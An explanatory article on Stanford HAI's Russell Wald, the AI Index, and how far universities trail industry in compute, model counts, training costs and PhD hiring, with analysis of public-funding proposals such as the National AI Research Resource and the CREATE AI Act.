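# Russell Wald on the AI Index and the computing gap between universities and industry

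## Who is Russell Wald, and what does he do for the AI Index?

Russell Wald is the executive director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The institute publishes the AI Index, an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence, and Wald sits on the committee that leads it. He uses its figures to argue that universities have fallen behind companies in building AI, that governments should fund university research to narrow the gap, and that lawmakers should base regulation on measured evidence. His degree is in political science and global studies, and he has spent most of his career explaining technology to governments.

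The argument depends on what it costs to make an AI model. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Compute means the calculation needed to train or run a model, or the hardware available to do it. Most of that calculation runs on GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that can do many simple sums at the same time. Nvidia's H100 GPU is a common unit for comparing compute. A university group with only a few such chips can study other people's models and invent new methods, but it cannot train a large model of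 its own.

### From the Hoover Institution to HAI

Wald studied at UCLA and worked for the Los Angeles World Affairs Council before coming to Stanford, where he started at the university's Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre. *Russell Wald*, a profile from George Mason University's National Security Institute, where he is a visiting fellow, gives the fullest account of those years. He managed Hoover's national security programme, ran a cyber boot camp for Congress, and worked as special assistant to two Hoover fellows, the intelligence scholar Amy Zegart and Ashton Carter, a Secretary of Defense under Barack Obama. From 2016 to 2020 he led Hoover's government relations, covering national security, cyber and technology policy.

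Stanford founded HAI in 2019, and Wald became its first director of policy in 2020. He later became managing director for policy and society. The Singapore FinTech Festival's speaker biography, *Russell Wald*, dates both jobs between 2020 and 2022. On 7 November 2023, Stanford HAI (2023) announced him as deputy director, in charge of research, education, policy, corporate programmes and administration.

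It is less clear when Wald became executive director. Audible's *Russell Wald (HAI)* (2024), a podcast listing dated 30 July 2024, still lists him as deputy director. HAI's note on a Semafor article of 22 November 2024 gives his title as executive director, but HAI may have written the note later. He was certainly in the post by 15 January 2025, when he gave a seminar on academia's place in AI. The Stanford Daily's *HAI executive director calls for reform in academia to stay competitive* (2025) covered the seminar. His job is more managerial than scholarly. He oversees the institute's finances, communications and industry programmes, as well as its research and policy work, and shapes its strategy with its faculty directors.

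According to *Russell Wald*, his official Stanford HAI biography, he also co-founded Stanford's Congressional Tech Policy Boot Camp, a course on emerging technology for Congress. This is a separate credit from the cyber boot camp from his time at Hoover, though clearly the same kind of work.

Wald co-wrote much of the work published under his name. The best known piece is *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a blueprint for a national research cloud of computing and data that researchers across the country could share. It came out of a Stanford policy practicum, a course in which students work on a current policy problem. Wald and Beth Jensen announced the practicum in February 2021. HAI credits the law professor Daniel Ho, who was also behind the idea, with research that took the research cloud from a concept to a proposal before Congress. In 2022 Wald co-wrote two more papers,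 one on data and compute for AI research and one proposing an international research institute.

By contrast, Stanford HAI's list of Wald's publications includes an August 2023 article that he wrote alone. It urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the research resource permanently in law. The later policy papers are joint work. Six people wrote the December 2024 brief on academia's role in public sector AI (research by universities, governments and other public-interest bodies), seven signed HAI's March 2025 submission on the federal AI Action Plan, and eight signed its December 2025 submission on American science. Since Wald put his name to these papers, it is fair to hold him to their recommendations, but less safe to quote their sentences as his own.

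### What the AI Index is

The AI Index is a long report full of charts, not a single score like a stock market index. The 2025 edition ran to 456 pages. The idea for it came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that periodically asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The first edition appeared in 2017, two years before HAI existed. There have been nine editions so far, one for each year from 2017 to 2026 except 2020. HAI released the ninth on 13 April 2026, with chapters on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion.

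Stanford HAI writes the *AI Index* for policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives and the general public. On its page about the report, HAI says that *The New York Times*, *Bloomberg* and *The Guardian* have cited it, and that senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to it. HAI also calls the Index one of the most credible sources in the world on AI, which is the publisher's opinion of its own product. Because the Index is widely used, readers can come across its figures far from the original charts.

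Most of the data comes from outside Stanford, and the staff collect it, check it, and turn it into charts and text. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) credits seven organisations with providing data: the research group Epoch AI, the code-hosting site GitHub, LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey, and the data firms Lightcast, Quid and Zeki. Epoch AI matters most for the comparison of companies and universities. Its researchers choose by hand which systems count as "notable models", based on whether a model advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or drew many citations. So when people write that "Stanford found" that a certain share of notable models came from industry, they are reporting a count that depends on Epoch AI's choices.

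### One seat among eighteen

Wald sits on the eighteen-member steering committee for the 2026 edition. When Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members on 20 January 2026, it named him as one of ten who were staying on. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, co-chair the committee. Sha Sajadieh of Stanford is the report's lead and editor-in-chief, and Loredana Fattorini manages the research.

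Wald is listed as an author of the report. His name is twenty-first of 23 in the recommended citation, but the order is alphabetical from the ninth name onwards, so his position doesn't show what he contributed. In the acknowledgements, Stanford HAI thanks the people who supplied data, analysis, advice or expert commentary for each chapter. It lists Wald under policy and governance and under public opinion, but not under research and development, the chapter with the headline that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. The people thanked for that chapter include Jean-Stanislas Denain, for Epoch AI's data, and committee members such as Gil, Perrault and James Landay.

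The list of thanks is limited evidence, because "advice" could cover many things and a committee member may well read and comment on chapters that don't credit him. Even so, when Wald quotes the figures on companies and universities, he is most likely relaying work that his colleagues did on another organisation's data. He speaks with authority because he knows the report well and helps to lead it, but judging by the credits, he didn't do the counting himself.

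Wald also oversees the finances and communications of the institute that publishes the report, so he has a larger part in presenting it to the public than his listing as a committee member suggests.

### Presenting the report in public

Wald explained the Index publicly before he ran HAI. In February 2024, as deputy director, he discussed the 2023 edition on a podcast from the Institute of International Finance, a trade body for banks. When the 2024 edition came out, he gave interviews to Bloomberg on 16 April and CBS News on 17 April, according to the National Security Institute's list of his appearances. That July, he was a guest on In AI We Trust?, a podcast from the nonprofit EqualAI, where he used the report to discuss the importance of academic research and the need for uniform benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

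In HAI's statement of 7 April on the launch of the 2025 Index, Wald recommended it as a source of data for informed decisions and as a way "to ensure AI is developed with human-centered values at its core". The second aim is an aspiration that no amount of data will ensure. The same evening, he and Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, presented highlights to startup founders and investors at the Manhattan offices of Union Square Ventures. The journalist Alex Konrad attended, and his article *What AI startup founders thought about Stanford’s 'wake-up call' report* (Konrad, 2025) opens with Wald's remark, "I certainly hope it's a wake-up call." When Konrad asked which finding had drawn the biggest response, Wald said it was that China was catching up with the United States, and that people outside the field were taken aback by how fast the gap had closed.

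Wald spoke more directly about universities in a talk in Singapore on 23 July 2025, which Fortune's *AI keeps getting more powerful* (2025) prints as a transcript. He said that training costs "remain out of reach for academia and most small players", and that nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 had come from industry. He ended on China again, predicting that if the trend continued, it would have passed the United States in model performance by the time he appeared the following year. According to the 2026 edition, American and Chinese models had swapped the lead several times since early 2025. Wald had the direction right, but the United States still led on that measure in March 2026, when Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7%.

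In 2026 he spoke to Fox News on the day of the release, again about China. At the end of April he and Sajadieh talked to *The Washington Post* about the Index and how much more excited the Chinese public is about adopting AI than the American public. That subject was close to his own work on the report, where he is credited in two chapters, including the one on public opinion.

His *Politico* interviews of April and May 2026 went well beyond it. They dealt partly with competition between the United States and China and partly with "world models", AI systems that predict what will happen in a physical environment, whereas language models predict the next word of a text. According to The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*, Wald recalled warning Congress about large language models before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and being ignored. He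 thinks the same thing is happening with world models, and that many lawmakers do not know what one is. This is his judgement as a policy advocate, drawn from experience in Washington, and not a finding of the AI Index, which he also presents.

### How independent is the Index?

HAI calls the Index "an independent initiative", but it has several ties to AI companies. Five of the eighteen committee members have a company among their affiliations. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. James Manyika is at Google, and Terah Lyons is at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Juan Carlos Niebles is affiliated with Stanford and the software company Salesforce, and Yoav Shoham with Stanford and the AI developer AI21 Labs.

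Companies also seem to help pay for the Index. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an outside summary, lists Google, OpenAI, the Indian technology company Infosys, Quid, the US National Science Foundation and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as supporting partners. The report's own partner page shows only logos, with no amounts or details of what each partner contributed. The summary needs some caution because it links another partner, Schmidt Sciences, to the medicine chapter, while the report lists Schmidt Sciences as a collaborator on the science chapter. If the summary's list of supporters is right, Quid both supports the Index and supplies data to it. Two other data suppliers, GitHub and LinkedIn, belong to Microsoft. HAI as a whole relies on philanthropy and invites unrestricted gifts, which may also support the Index.

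HAI responds to this concern in the introduction to the 2026 edition. HAI concedes there that organisations with a stake in the technology's success produce much of the field's data, and presents the Index as the neutral measurement that such a field needs. It also lets anyone download the raw data and charts. Outsiders can therefore redraw a chart and catch a mistake, but they can't tell from a spreadsheet which topics the committee decided to leave out or how a supplier gathered its numbers.

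The research chapter offers better evidence of the report's independence. Near the top, Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as developers that no longer disclose basic facts about how they trained some of their largest systems. Two of the three are reported supporters, and two have people on the committee. A publisher anxious to please them would have put this somewhere less prominent. Clark, Manyika and Lyons are not credited on that chapter, though Shoham is.

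In Wald's case, however, Stanford's interest deserves the most attention. HAI, a Stanford institute, compiles figures that show universities falling behind, and Wald, its executive director, cites them when he asks governments to fund university research. Seven of the eighteen committee members, including Wald, are at Stanford. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and it helps that an outside group, Epoch AI, decides which models to count. But the Index is not independent of HAI, which produces it and has a position on what governments should do about the results.

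## How far have universities fallen behind industry in building AI models?

In 2025, universities working alone built two of the 102 AI models that Epoch AI counts as notable, according to the 2026 edition of the AI Index. Companies built 93, companies and universities together built five, and two came from elsewhere. Stanford HAI puts industry's share at 91.2%. OpenAI alone released 20, Google 14 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Tsinghua University in Beijing had a part in four, and the University of Illinois in three.

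The gap has widened unevenly. Universities released more notable models than companies until 2014, when industry took the lead. For 2022, the Index listed 32 significant models from industry and three from academia, according to a Washington Post article republished by ITPro Today. The gap looked smaller in the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which lists 51 industry models, 15 academic models and a record 21 joint models for 2023. Academics therefore helped build 36 of that year's 89 models, or 40%. For 2024, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) attributes nearly 90% of models to industry and none to academia. In 2025, academics helped build only 7%, even with joint models included.

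Wald's figure of nearly 90%, from his Singapore talk, matches this. The figures he reportedly gave the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in November 2024 were less accurate. In *Universities, Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research, Fight for Change*, Kantrowitz writes that Wald said industry had produced 22 significant breakthroughs in 2022 and academia three. The Index counted 32 for industry, so one of the two men probably got the number wrong, which makes the gap look smaller than it was. More importantly, the figures were out of date. The Index had published its 2023 count that April, with 51 for industry and 15 for academia, a ratio of about three to one, compared with about ten to one in 2022.

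A month later Wald co-authored a brief that did use the newer count. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports 51 models from industry, 15 from academia, two from governments and none from nonprofits. It omits the 21 models that industry and academia built together, which outnumbered academia's own.

### Why the counts keep changing

Epoch AI's staff keep adding models to their hand-picked list for years, including older ones they had missed. *AI's great compression* (Buntz, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition's total of 61 models for 2024. In the 2026 edition, a chart that sorts models by how their developers release them shows 98 for the same year. Even that may be too low, because the chart leaves out models Epoch AI has not sorted.

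| Year of release | Industry | Academia | Joint | Total when first reported | Total in the 2026 chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 3 | – | – | 91 |
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 89 | 119 |
| 2024 | nearly 90% | 0 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | 93 | 2 | 5 | 102 | 102 |

The table shows each edition's counts at publication, so it is a poor guide to exact changes from year to year. The total for 2025 will probably rise. Models can qualify by attracting many citations, which takes time, so later revisions might favour academic models. If so, the first count for any year understates academia's share. But it would take a great many late additions to substantially change industry's lead of 93 models to two.

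### What a count of models misses

The count gives every model the same weight, whether it cost a few thousand dollars or hundreds of millions. It also covers only models that developers have announced, as Epoch AI notes, and Stanford HAI warns readers not to treat it as a census. HAI is less careful in the first takeaway of the 2026 edition, where it credits industry with over 90% of "notable frontier models". A model can be notable for its citations or historical importance without being among the most capable of its time.

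For 2023, the Index also used a Stanford database to count foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Industry produced 72.5% of these, compared with 57% of that year's notable models, and joint work was far rarer among foundation models. According to the 2026 edition, most foundation models in science come from collaborations between sectors, and small ones can do very well. One protein model with 111 million parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, beat the previous leading methods on a standard test.

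The count also leaves out inventions. Universities have a strong record there, but Klyman and colleagues overstate it when they open their brief by claiming that academic researchers invented nearly all of AI's core technologies. The transformer, the design behind virtually every modern language model, came from Google.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, makes an open model called Olmo. On a 2025 mathematics competition for high-school students, Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4, from the company xAI, scored 92.7%. A version of Olmo with 32 billion parameters is nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls the results comparable, which overstates their similarity given the gap of almost 15 points. Still, an organisation outside industry got much closer on this test than the count of models would suggest.

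### What it costs to train a model

The 2024 edition estimates that training Google's first transformer in 2017 cost about $930. RoBERTa Large, a language model from 2019, cost about $160,000, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, cost $4.3 million. For 2023, the estimates are $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Klyman and colleagues use the lowest and highest figures to show how universities fell behind industry. However, some models fall between these extremes, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B, also from 2023, at $3.9 million.

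No company paid these exact sums. Epoch AI's researchers work from papers and press releases to estimate which chips a developer used, how many, for how long and how intensively. That gives them a number of chip-hours, which they multiply by the price of renting such a chip from a cloud company:

cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

A company that owns its chips pays less than the cloud estimates. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) made a second set of estimates, with a grant from the AI Index. They started from the price of the hardware and assumed that it loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out. They then counted only the value lost during the training run, plus the electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million. Gemini Ultra's figure is less than a sixth of its cloud estimate,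 which was higher than GPT-4's.

Klyman and colleagues are wrong to write that Gemini Ultra cost Google almost $200 million "to develop". The figure is a rental price, but Google used its own chips, and it covers only the final training run, not earlier development. Still, a university would have to rent or buy the chips to train such a model, so the rental price is the better guide to what it would pay. Buying would cost more. Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million, which a company can spread over many models.

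The final run is also only part of the expense. In the same study, all the computing used to develop a model, including experiments and failed attempts, comes to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Researchers and engineers account for 29% to 49% of the total cost, if their shares in the company are included. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth of it going to the final runs of models it released. Leading the field therefore costs much more than the usual figures, but a follower who knows what worked can skip many of the experiments and get similar results for a fraction of the price.

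The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs, so more recent figures have to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from 2025, cost $490 million to train. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive run costing roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Cottier and colleagues had found costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would have meant an eighteenfold rise by then. Growth may have slowed, or the most expensive runs may be missing from the data because companies now disclose so little about their largest models.

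Total spending has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

### Who has the chips

In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Kantrowitz gives a top price of $40,000 a chip. At that price, Princeton's order would cost $12 million and Meta's would cost $14 billion.

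Klyman and colleagues use this pair of orders to illustrate the gap, and it fits their claim that companies have over 1,000 times more compute than universities. The comparison is lopsided because it sets one university's cluster against the stock of a very large company, which needs many of its chips to run products for its users. They also write that Microsoft planned to have 1.8 million H100s by the end of 2024, but Kantrowitz reports the target as 1.8 million GPUs, which could include other, slower chips. If they had all been H100s, Microsoft would have held about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, based on Epoch AI's later estimates.

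Those estimates convert every type of AI chip into the number of H100s that could do the same work. At the end of 2025 the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and since 2022 the total had more than tripled each year. Epoch AI infers the numbers largely from companies' revenues, so they are approximate, but they show how quickly a university's purchase shrinks as a share of world capacity. A cluster of 300 H100s was about one part in 8,300 of that capacity in early 2024 and about one part in 57,000 by the end of 2025.

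Most academics have far less computing power than Princeton's cluster provides. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Kantrowitz puts Stanford's total at roughly 300 GPUs, and the Washington Post found that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 in total. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian university systems had an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users in 2024. Most were A100s, the generation before the H100.

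Published research is consistent with this. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, only 11.7% used nine or more. GPU use is growing, though, and the share of papers using just one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025. About half of the 2025 papers did not report both the type and the number of chips. Companies with huge clusters may be less willing to report these details, which would make the typical project look smaller than it is.

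There is also a wide gap among universities, and those that can buy several hundred H100s are better off than most. Allen and Taufer report that computing research spending at the 90th percentile of American PhD-granting departments recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in one year, while spending near the bottom barely changed.

### Could American universities build ChatGPT?

In 2024 Wald told Kantrowitz that even if every American university joined forces, they could not build a version of ChatGPT. It is his most striking claim about the gap, and it is possible to check part of it. Klyman and colleagues list 384 H100s at Harvard, 600 at the University of Texas at Austin and 300 at Princeton, or 1,284 in all. The time those chips would need for a training run is:

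time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

If an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the cluster achieves 40% of its top speed, the chips would together do about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second (author's calculation, like the times below). Training GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so a run of that size would take the cluster about a week. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵. A run of that size would take about 16 months at 40% of top speed, 21 months at 30%, and a little over a year at 50%.

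Larger models would take years to train on the same 1,284 chips. Gemini Ultra would take about three years, based on the 2024 edition's figure of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Grok 4 would take about 22, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours.

If Wald meant something like the first ChatGPT, he was wrong about the chips. Three universities together had enough, and there were others elsewhere in the country. If he meant the ChatGPT of late 2024, which ran on models of GPT-4's class or better, he was right in practice. The 16-month figure is for one perfect training run, in which chips in three states work as a single machine and nobody at Harvard, Austin or Princeton uses them for anything else. Cottier and colleagues estimate that including experiments multiplies the computing needed by 1.2 to 4, which would extend the project to between about a year and a half and five years.

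Besides chips, the universities would need training data, a large team, and someone in charge of the whole effort. GPT-4's technical report lists 284 contributors. On the other hand, the universities would be copying an existing product, which is cheaper than inventing one.

### Where new PhDs go

Wald also argues that universities are losing researchers to industry. He told Kantrowitz that new AI PhDs went into industry and academia in about equal numbers in 2011, but that 70% were now going into industry. According to The Stanford Daily, he told his Stanford seminar in January 2025 that around 70% went to industry and 20% to academia. He did not give the year of the 70% figure, but according to the brief he co-signed, nearly 70% were going into industry by 2020.

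The figure was old but roughly right when he used it. The 2026 edition has annual numbers for the United States and Canada from a survey of computing departments. In 2011, 64 new AI PhDs went into industry and 63 into academia. Industry's share reached 77% in 2022 and was still about 72% in 2023, but it fell to 65% for the class of 2024, so 70% is now too high.

The number of graduates taking academic jobs rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number going into industry rose only from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, which is an awkward finding for its executive director. However, HAI's summary is a little careless. In one of the chapter's highlights, HAI reports that industry's share stayed flat, but the share fell while the number of people stayed flat. HAI also attributes all of the growth to academia, which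 took 66 of the 80 extra graduates.

Two years of data on a few hundred people a year are not enough to show whether the trend has turned. The numbers cover only new graduates, so they leave out professors who move to companies. Pay gives professors a strong reason to move. Klyman and colleagues put average pay for an American computer science professor at $113,000, against $335,000 in total compensation for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. The chart also doesn't separate permanent academic posts from temporary ones, and some of the new PhDs who stayed in universities may be on short contracts and could leave for industry when those end.

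## Why does Wald want public money for university AI research, and would it close the gap?

Wald wants governments to pay for university AI research because he thinks universities do valuable work that companies won't, and that most universities can't afford the compute this work now takes. In November 2024 he told Kantrowitz that Congress was discussing $400–500 million a year for six years. That would give many more academics a useful amount of compute, but universities would still have far less than the leading companies.

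### The argument for public funding

In their December 2024 brief, Klyman, Wald and colleagues start from incentives. Academics can follow their curiosity for years without producing anything to sell, while companies have to think about their next product. Wald gave Kantrowitz the examples of GPS, MRI scanners and the internet, which he called "things that no investor would ever put any money into", because the investors would be dead before they saw much profit.

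His examples are stronger evidence for public funding than for spending it at universities. The US military developed GPS and paid for the network that grew into the internet, although universities did much of the work on that network. Only MRI came mainly from university laboratories. Klyman and colleagues are more careful in the brief, where they credit both government and academic laboratories.

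Companies also fund some long-term science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its developers a Nobel Prize, and Klyman and colleagues present it as an example for universities to follow. A better argument for public funding is that companies choose what to study and what to share. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), the blueprint that Wald co-wrote, cites a study which found that private AI research covers a narrower range of topics than academic research. It also notes that after DeepMind announced AlphaFold, a group led by University of Washington scientists built an open-source competitor, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind later shared AlphaFold widely, but nobody could have forced it to.

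Klyman and colleagues also argue that universities have to train the next generation. If students can only learn how the most powerful systems work by joining a company, they will join one, and fewer will be left to teach. HAI's co-directors and a colleague, though not Wald, go further in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), treating reports that Meta offered some researchers packages of around $100 million as a sign that universities are failing to train enough experts. The reports are weak evidence for this, because offers of that size show how much companies will pay for a few exceptional people, and a university with more GPUs would not quickly produce more of them.

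Another argument is that academics can advise governments with fewer conflicts of interest than the companies that lobby them. The comparison is fair, but HAI has conflicts too. In the 2021 blueprint, Ho and colleagues disclose that HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. HAI's policy helps by barring donors from dictating research topics or blocking publication. But academics have a stake in whether the government gives universities more money, whoever their donors are.

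The argument also depends on whether a lack of compute is what holds universities back. Klyman and colleagues write that without enough compute, academics cannot complete even basic projects that involve building small foundation models. But three years earlier, Wald and his co-authors wrote in the blueprint that not all academic AI research needs large-scale compute, and they expected a basic allowance to meet most researchers' needs. The shortage matters most for researchers who want to train large models or study how a model's behaviour changes with size.

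### What Wald and his co-authors propose

Klyman and colleagues want more public funding, a different way of organising research, and new institutions to carry it out. They cite a proposal from the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, for $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence. They also want shared computing, and money for universities to acquire training data. Their example is Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, which they say has over 10,000 H100 chips for academics.

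A professor with a handful of graduate students could make only limited use of more chips, so the brief also calls for "team science", in which large groups from several disciplines share engineers, data and computing. Physicists already work this way at the particle laboratories CERN and Fermilab. Universities would have to change how they give credit and award tenure, because a young researcher who spends three years on shared software may have few papers to show for it.

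The new institutions would be government-backed research bodies like RAND, MITRE and the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. Klyman and colleagues want them to provide "a public option for safe and trustworthy AI". They would give academics access to companies' computing and data, perhaps at a discount, though according to the brief, discounts would not make up for a lack of in-house compute.

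Wald and seven others signed Stanford HAI's December 2025 response to the White House, which centres on team science (Stanford HAI, 2025). They propose a consortium of universities, government and companies, with dedicated laboratories and its own open models. Scientists, computer scientists and software engineers would work side by side. They also ask the government to require that publicly funded AI software and datasets be open. They call shared national computing "an essential first step" and say the country needs to go beyond grants to individuals.

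HAI's own grants are far smaller than a laboratory with a permanent engineering staff would need. In November 2026 it announced that seven interdisciplinary teams would share $3.5 million, an average of $500,000 each. At the industry pay of $335,000 a year that Klyman and colleagues quote, the average grant would cover one research scientist for about 18 months (author's calculation).

### From the research cloud to the CREATE AI Act

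HAI began campaigning for shared computing in March 2020 with an open letter, signed by the leaders of 22 universities, that called for a national research cloud. In January 2021 Congress set up a task force to plan one, called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Wald had built a coalition of universities, companies and civil society groups and lobbied for the task force, as he and his co-authors disclose in the blueprint. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's co-director, joined the task force.

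The blueprint followed in October 2021. Ho and colleagues recommended giving computing time to any academic whose university lets them lead research projects, in any field that uses AI. Everyone eligible would get a basic amount without a lengthy application, and those who needed more would compete for it. Canada's national computing service already worked this way. They also wanted to open up government data, such as satellite images and employment records, because computing time doesn't help researchers who have no data to use it on.

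The task force's final report put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, according to HPCwire. That is about $430 million a year, in line with the figure Wald later gave. In 2023, a bipartisan group from both houses of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish the NAIRR in law, according to American Action Forum. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, started a pilot in January 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the pilot was meant to last two years and that the House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024.

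Wald and Li went to Washington two months later to try to get the bill passed before that Congress ended. At first ten people signed up for their briefing, but about 200 congressional staff came. Seventy-eight companies, universities and other institutions, including Google and Princeton, had just written to congressional leaders in support of the bill. Wald told Kantrowitz it was "probably one of the top easy things to pass on any AI agenda". It didn't pass, and its supporters had to start again in the next Congress.

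In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the new version by 29 votes to none. The bill had reached the same stage in 2024, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that it will become law. According to Roll Call (2026), a separate draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would also write the NAIRR into law, but in a package that overrides many state AI laws. That could give the NAIRR another route through Congress, or tie an uncontroversial programme to a very controversial proposal.

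NSF has gone ahead without the bill. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs. In September it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with a sister centre in Texas, $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre. Its tasks include building a single national portal, training users and coordinating the organisations that supply the computing (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The award comes to $7 million a year and mostly pays for services and coordination, not a large stock of new chips. By the time of the award, the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

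Bruch also reports that Ashley Atkins, the centre's deputy director, described it as aligned with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy leads the mission and is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. The mission resembles the government-backed institutions that Wald and his co-authors want, but it puts the laboratories and the government's priorities first, whereas the NAIRR exists to serve researchers at any American university. A permanent law would still matter to Wald because NSF can more easily drop a programme that Congress has not told it to run.

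### How much computing would the money buy?

Klyman and colleagues compare the $340 billion that the AI industry invested worldwide in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that US agencies gave to academic AI research, a ratio of more than 225 to one. In the blueprint, Ho and colleagues cite AI Index figures that put the American share of private AI investment at about 35% in 2020. If the same share applied to the $340 billion, the ratio for the US alone would be about 80 to one (author's calculation). The industry also spends much of its money on turning research into products, spending that universities don't need to match.

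The December 2025 response also puts US private AI investment in 2024 too high, at $150.8 billion, while the AI Index's headline US figure for that year was $109.1 billion. The gap between universities and industry is enormous on any of these figures, so it is odd that HAI's papers keep overstating it.

The sum before Congress is easier to test. The table shows the results if $450 million a year, the middle of Wald's range, all went to H100s at Kantrowitz's top price of $40,000. The training times use the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for three universities. All results are the author's calculations.

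| | One year of funding | Six years of funding |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPUs | 11,250 | 67,500 |
| Share of world AI capacity at the end of 2025 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Time to train a model like GPT-4 | 54 days | 9 days |
| Time to train a model like Grok 4 | 2.5 years | 5 months |

The real numbers would be lower, since a computing centre also needs buildings, networking, electricity and staff. The six-year column is especially generous because it assumes the first chips are still worth running when the last ones arrive. Grok 4 would also be a very old model by then. World computing capacity is growing so fast that the public share would shrink even as the number of public chips grew.

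Still, one year's money would buy roughly as many GPUs as Klyman and colleagues say the Swiss centre has. If the 900 or so teams in the NAIRR pilot shared them equally, each would have about 12, three times as many as a typical academic could use in 2024. Researchers at poorer universities, some of whom have almost none now, would gain most. A national centre could also occasionally set aside several thousand GPUs for one large project, which hardly any university can do alone.

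Universities would need far more money to catch up with the leading companies. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spends $450 million on computing and infrastructure about every four days. Even the $32 billion a year that the commission proposed for all civilian AI research is less than Anthropic's annual rate of nearly $40 billion. Klyman and colleagues call the CREATE AI Act a "transformational, once-in-a-generation investment", but that is true at most of access for academics. Congress is not considering anything that would put universities at the frontier.

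### Would universities become more dependent on big companies?

Some critics of corporate power in AI think shared computing could make matters worse. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* summarises a paper by Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Whittaker argues that academics already depend on a few companies for data and computing, and compares the companies' influence with the US military's influence over earlier scientific research. A researcher who needs Google's cloud may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass Google.

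AI Now and another research institute, Data & Society, made the same case to the NAIRR task force in October 2021. According to FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, they warned that the government would end up subsidising the companies that control the infrastructure and wanted the launch paused. In 2024 AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, raised a similar objection to the $32 billion plan and asked for stronger rules on companies instead.

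In the blueprint, Ho and colleagues proposed that the government start by renting computing time from commercial clouds, which were available immediately and familiar to researchers, while testing a publicly owned system for the long run. They estimated that renting from Amazon for five years would cost 7.5 times as much as owning a machine like Summit, a government supercomputer, if researchers used it constantly, and 2.8 times as much if use fluctuated heavily. The government would have needed an 88% discount to match Summit's cost, but a major university had negotiated only 10%.

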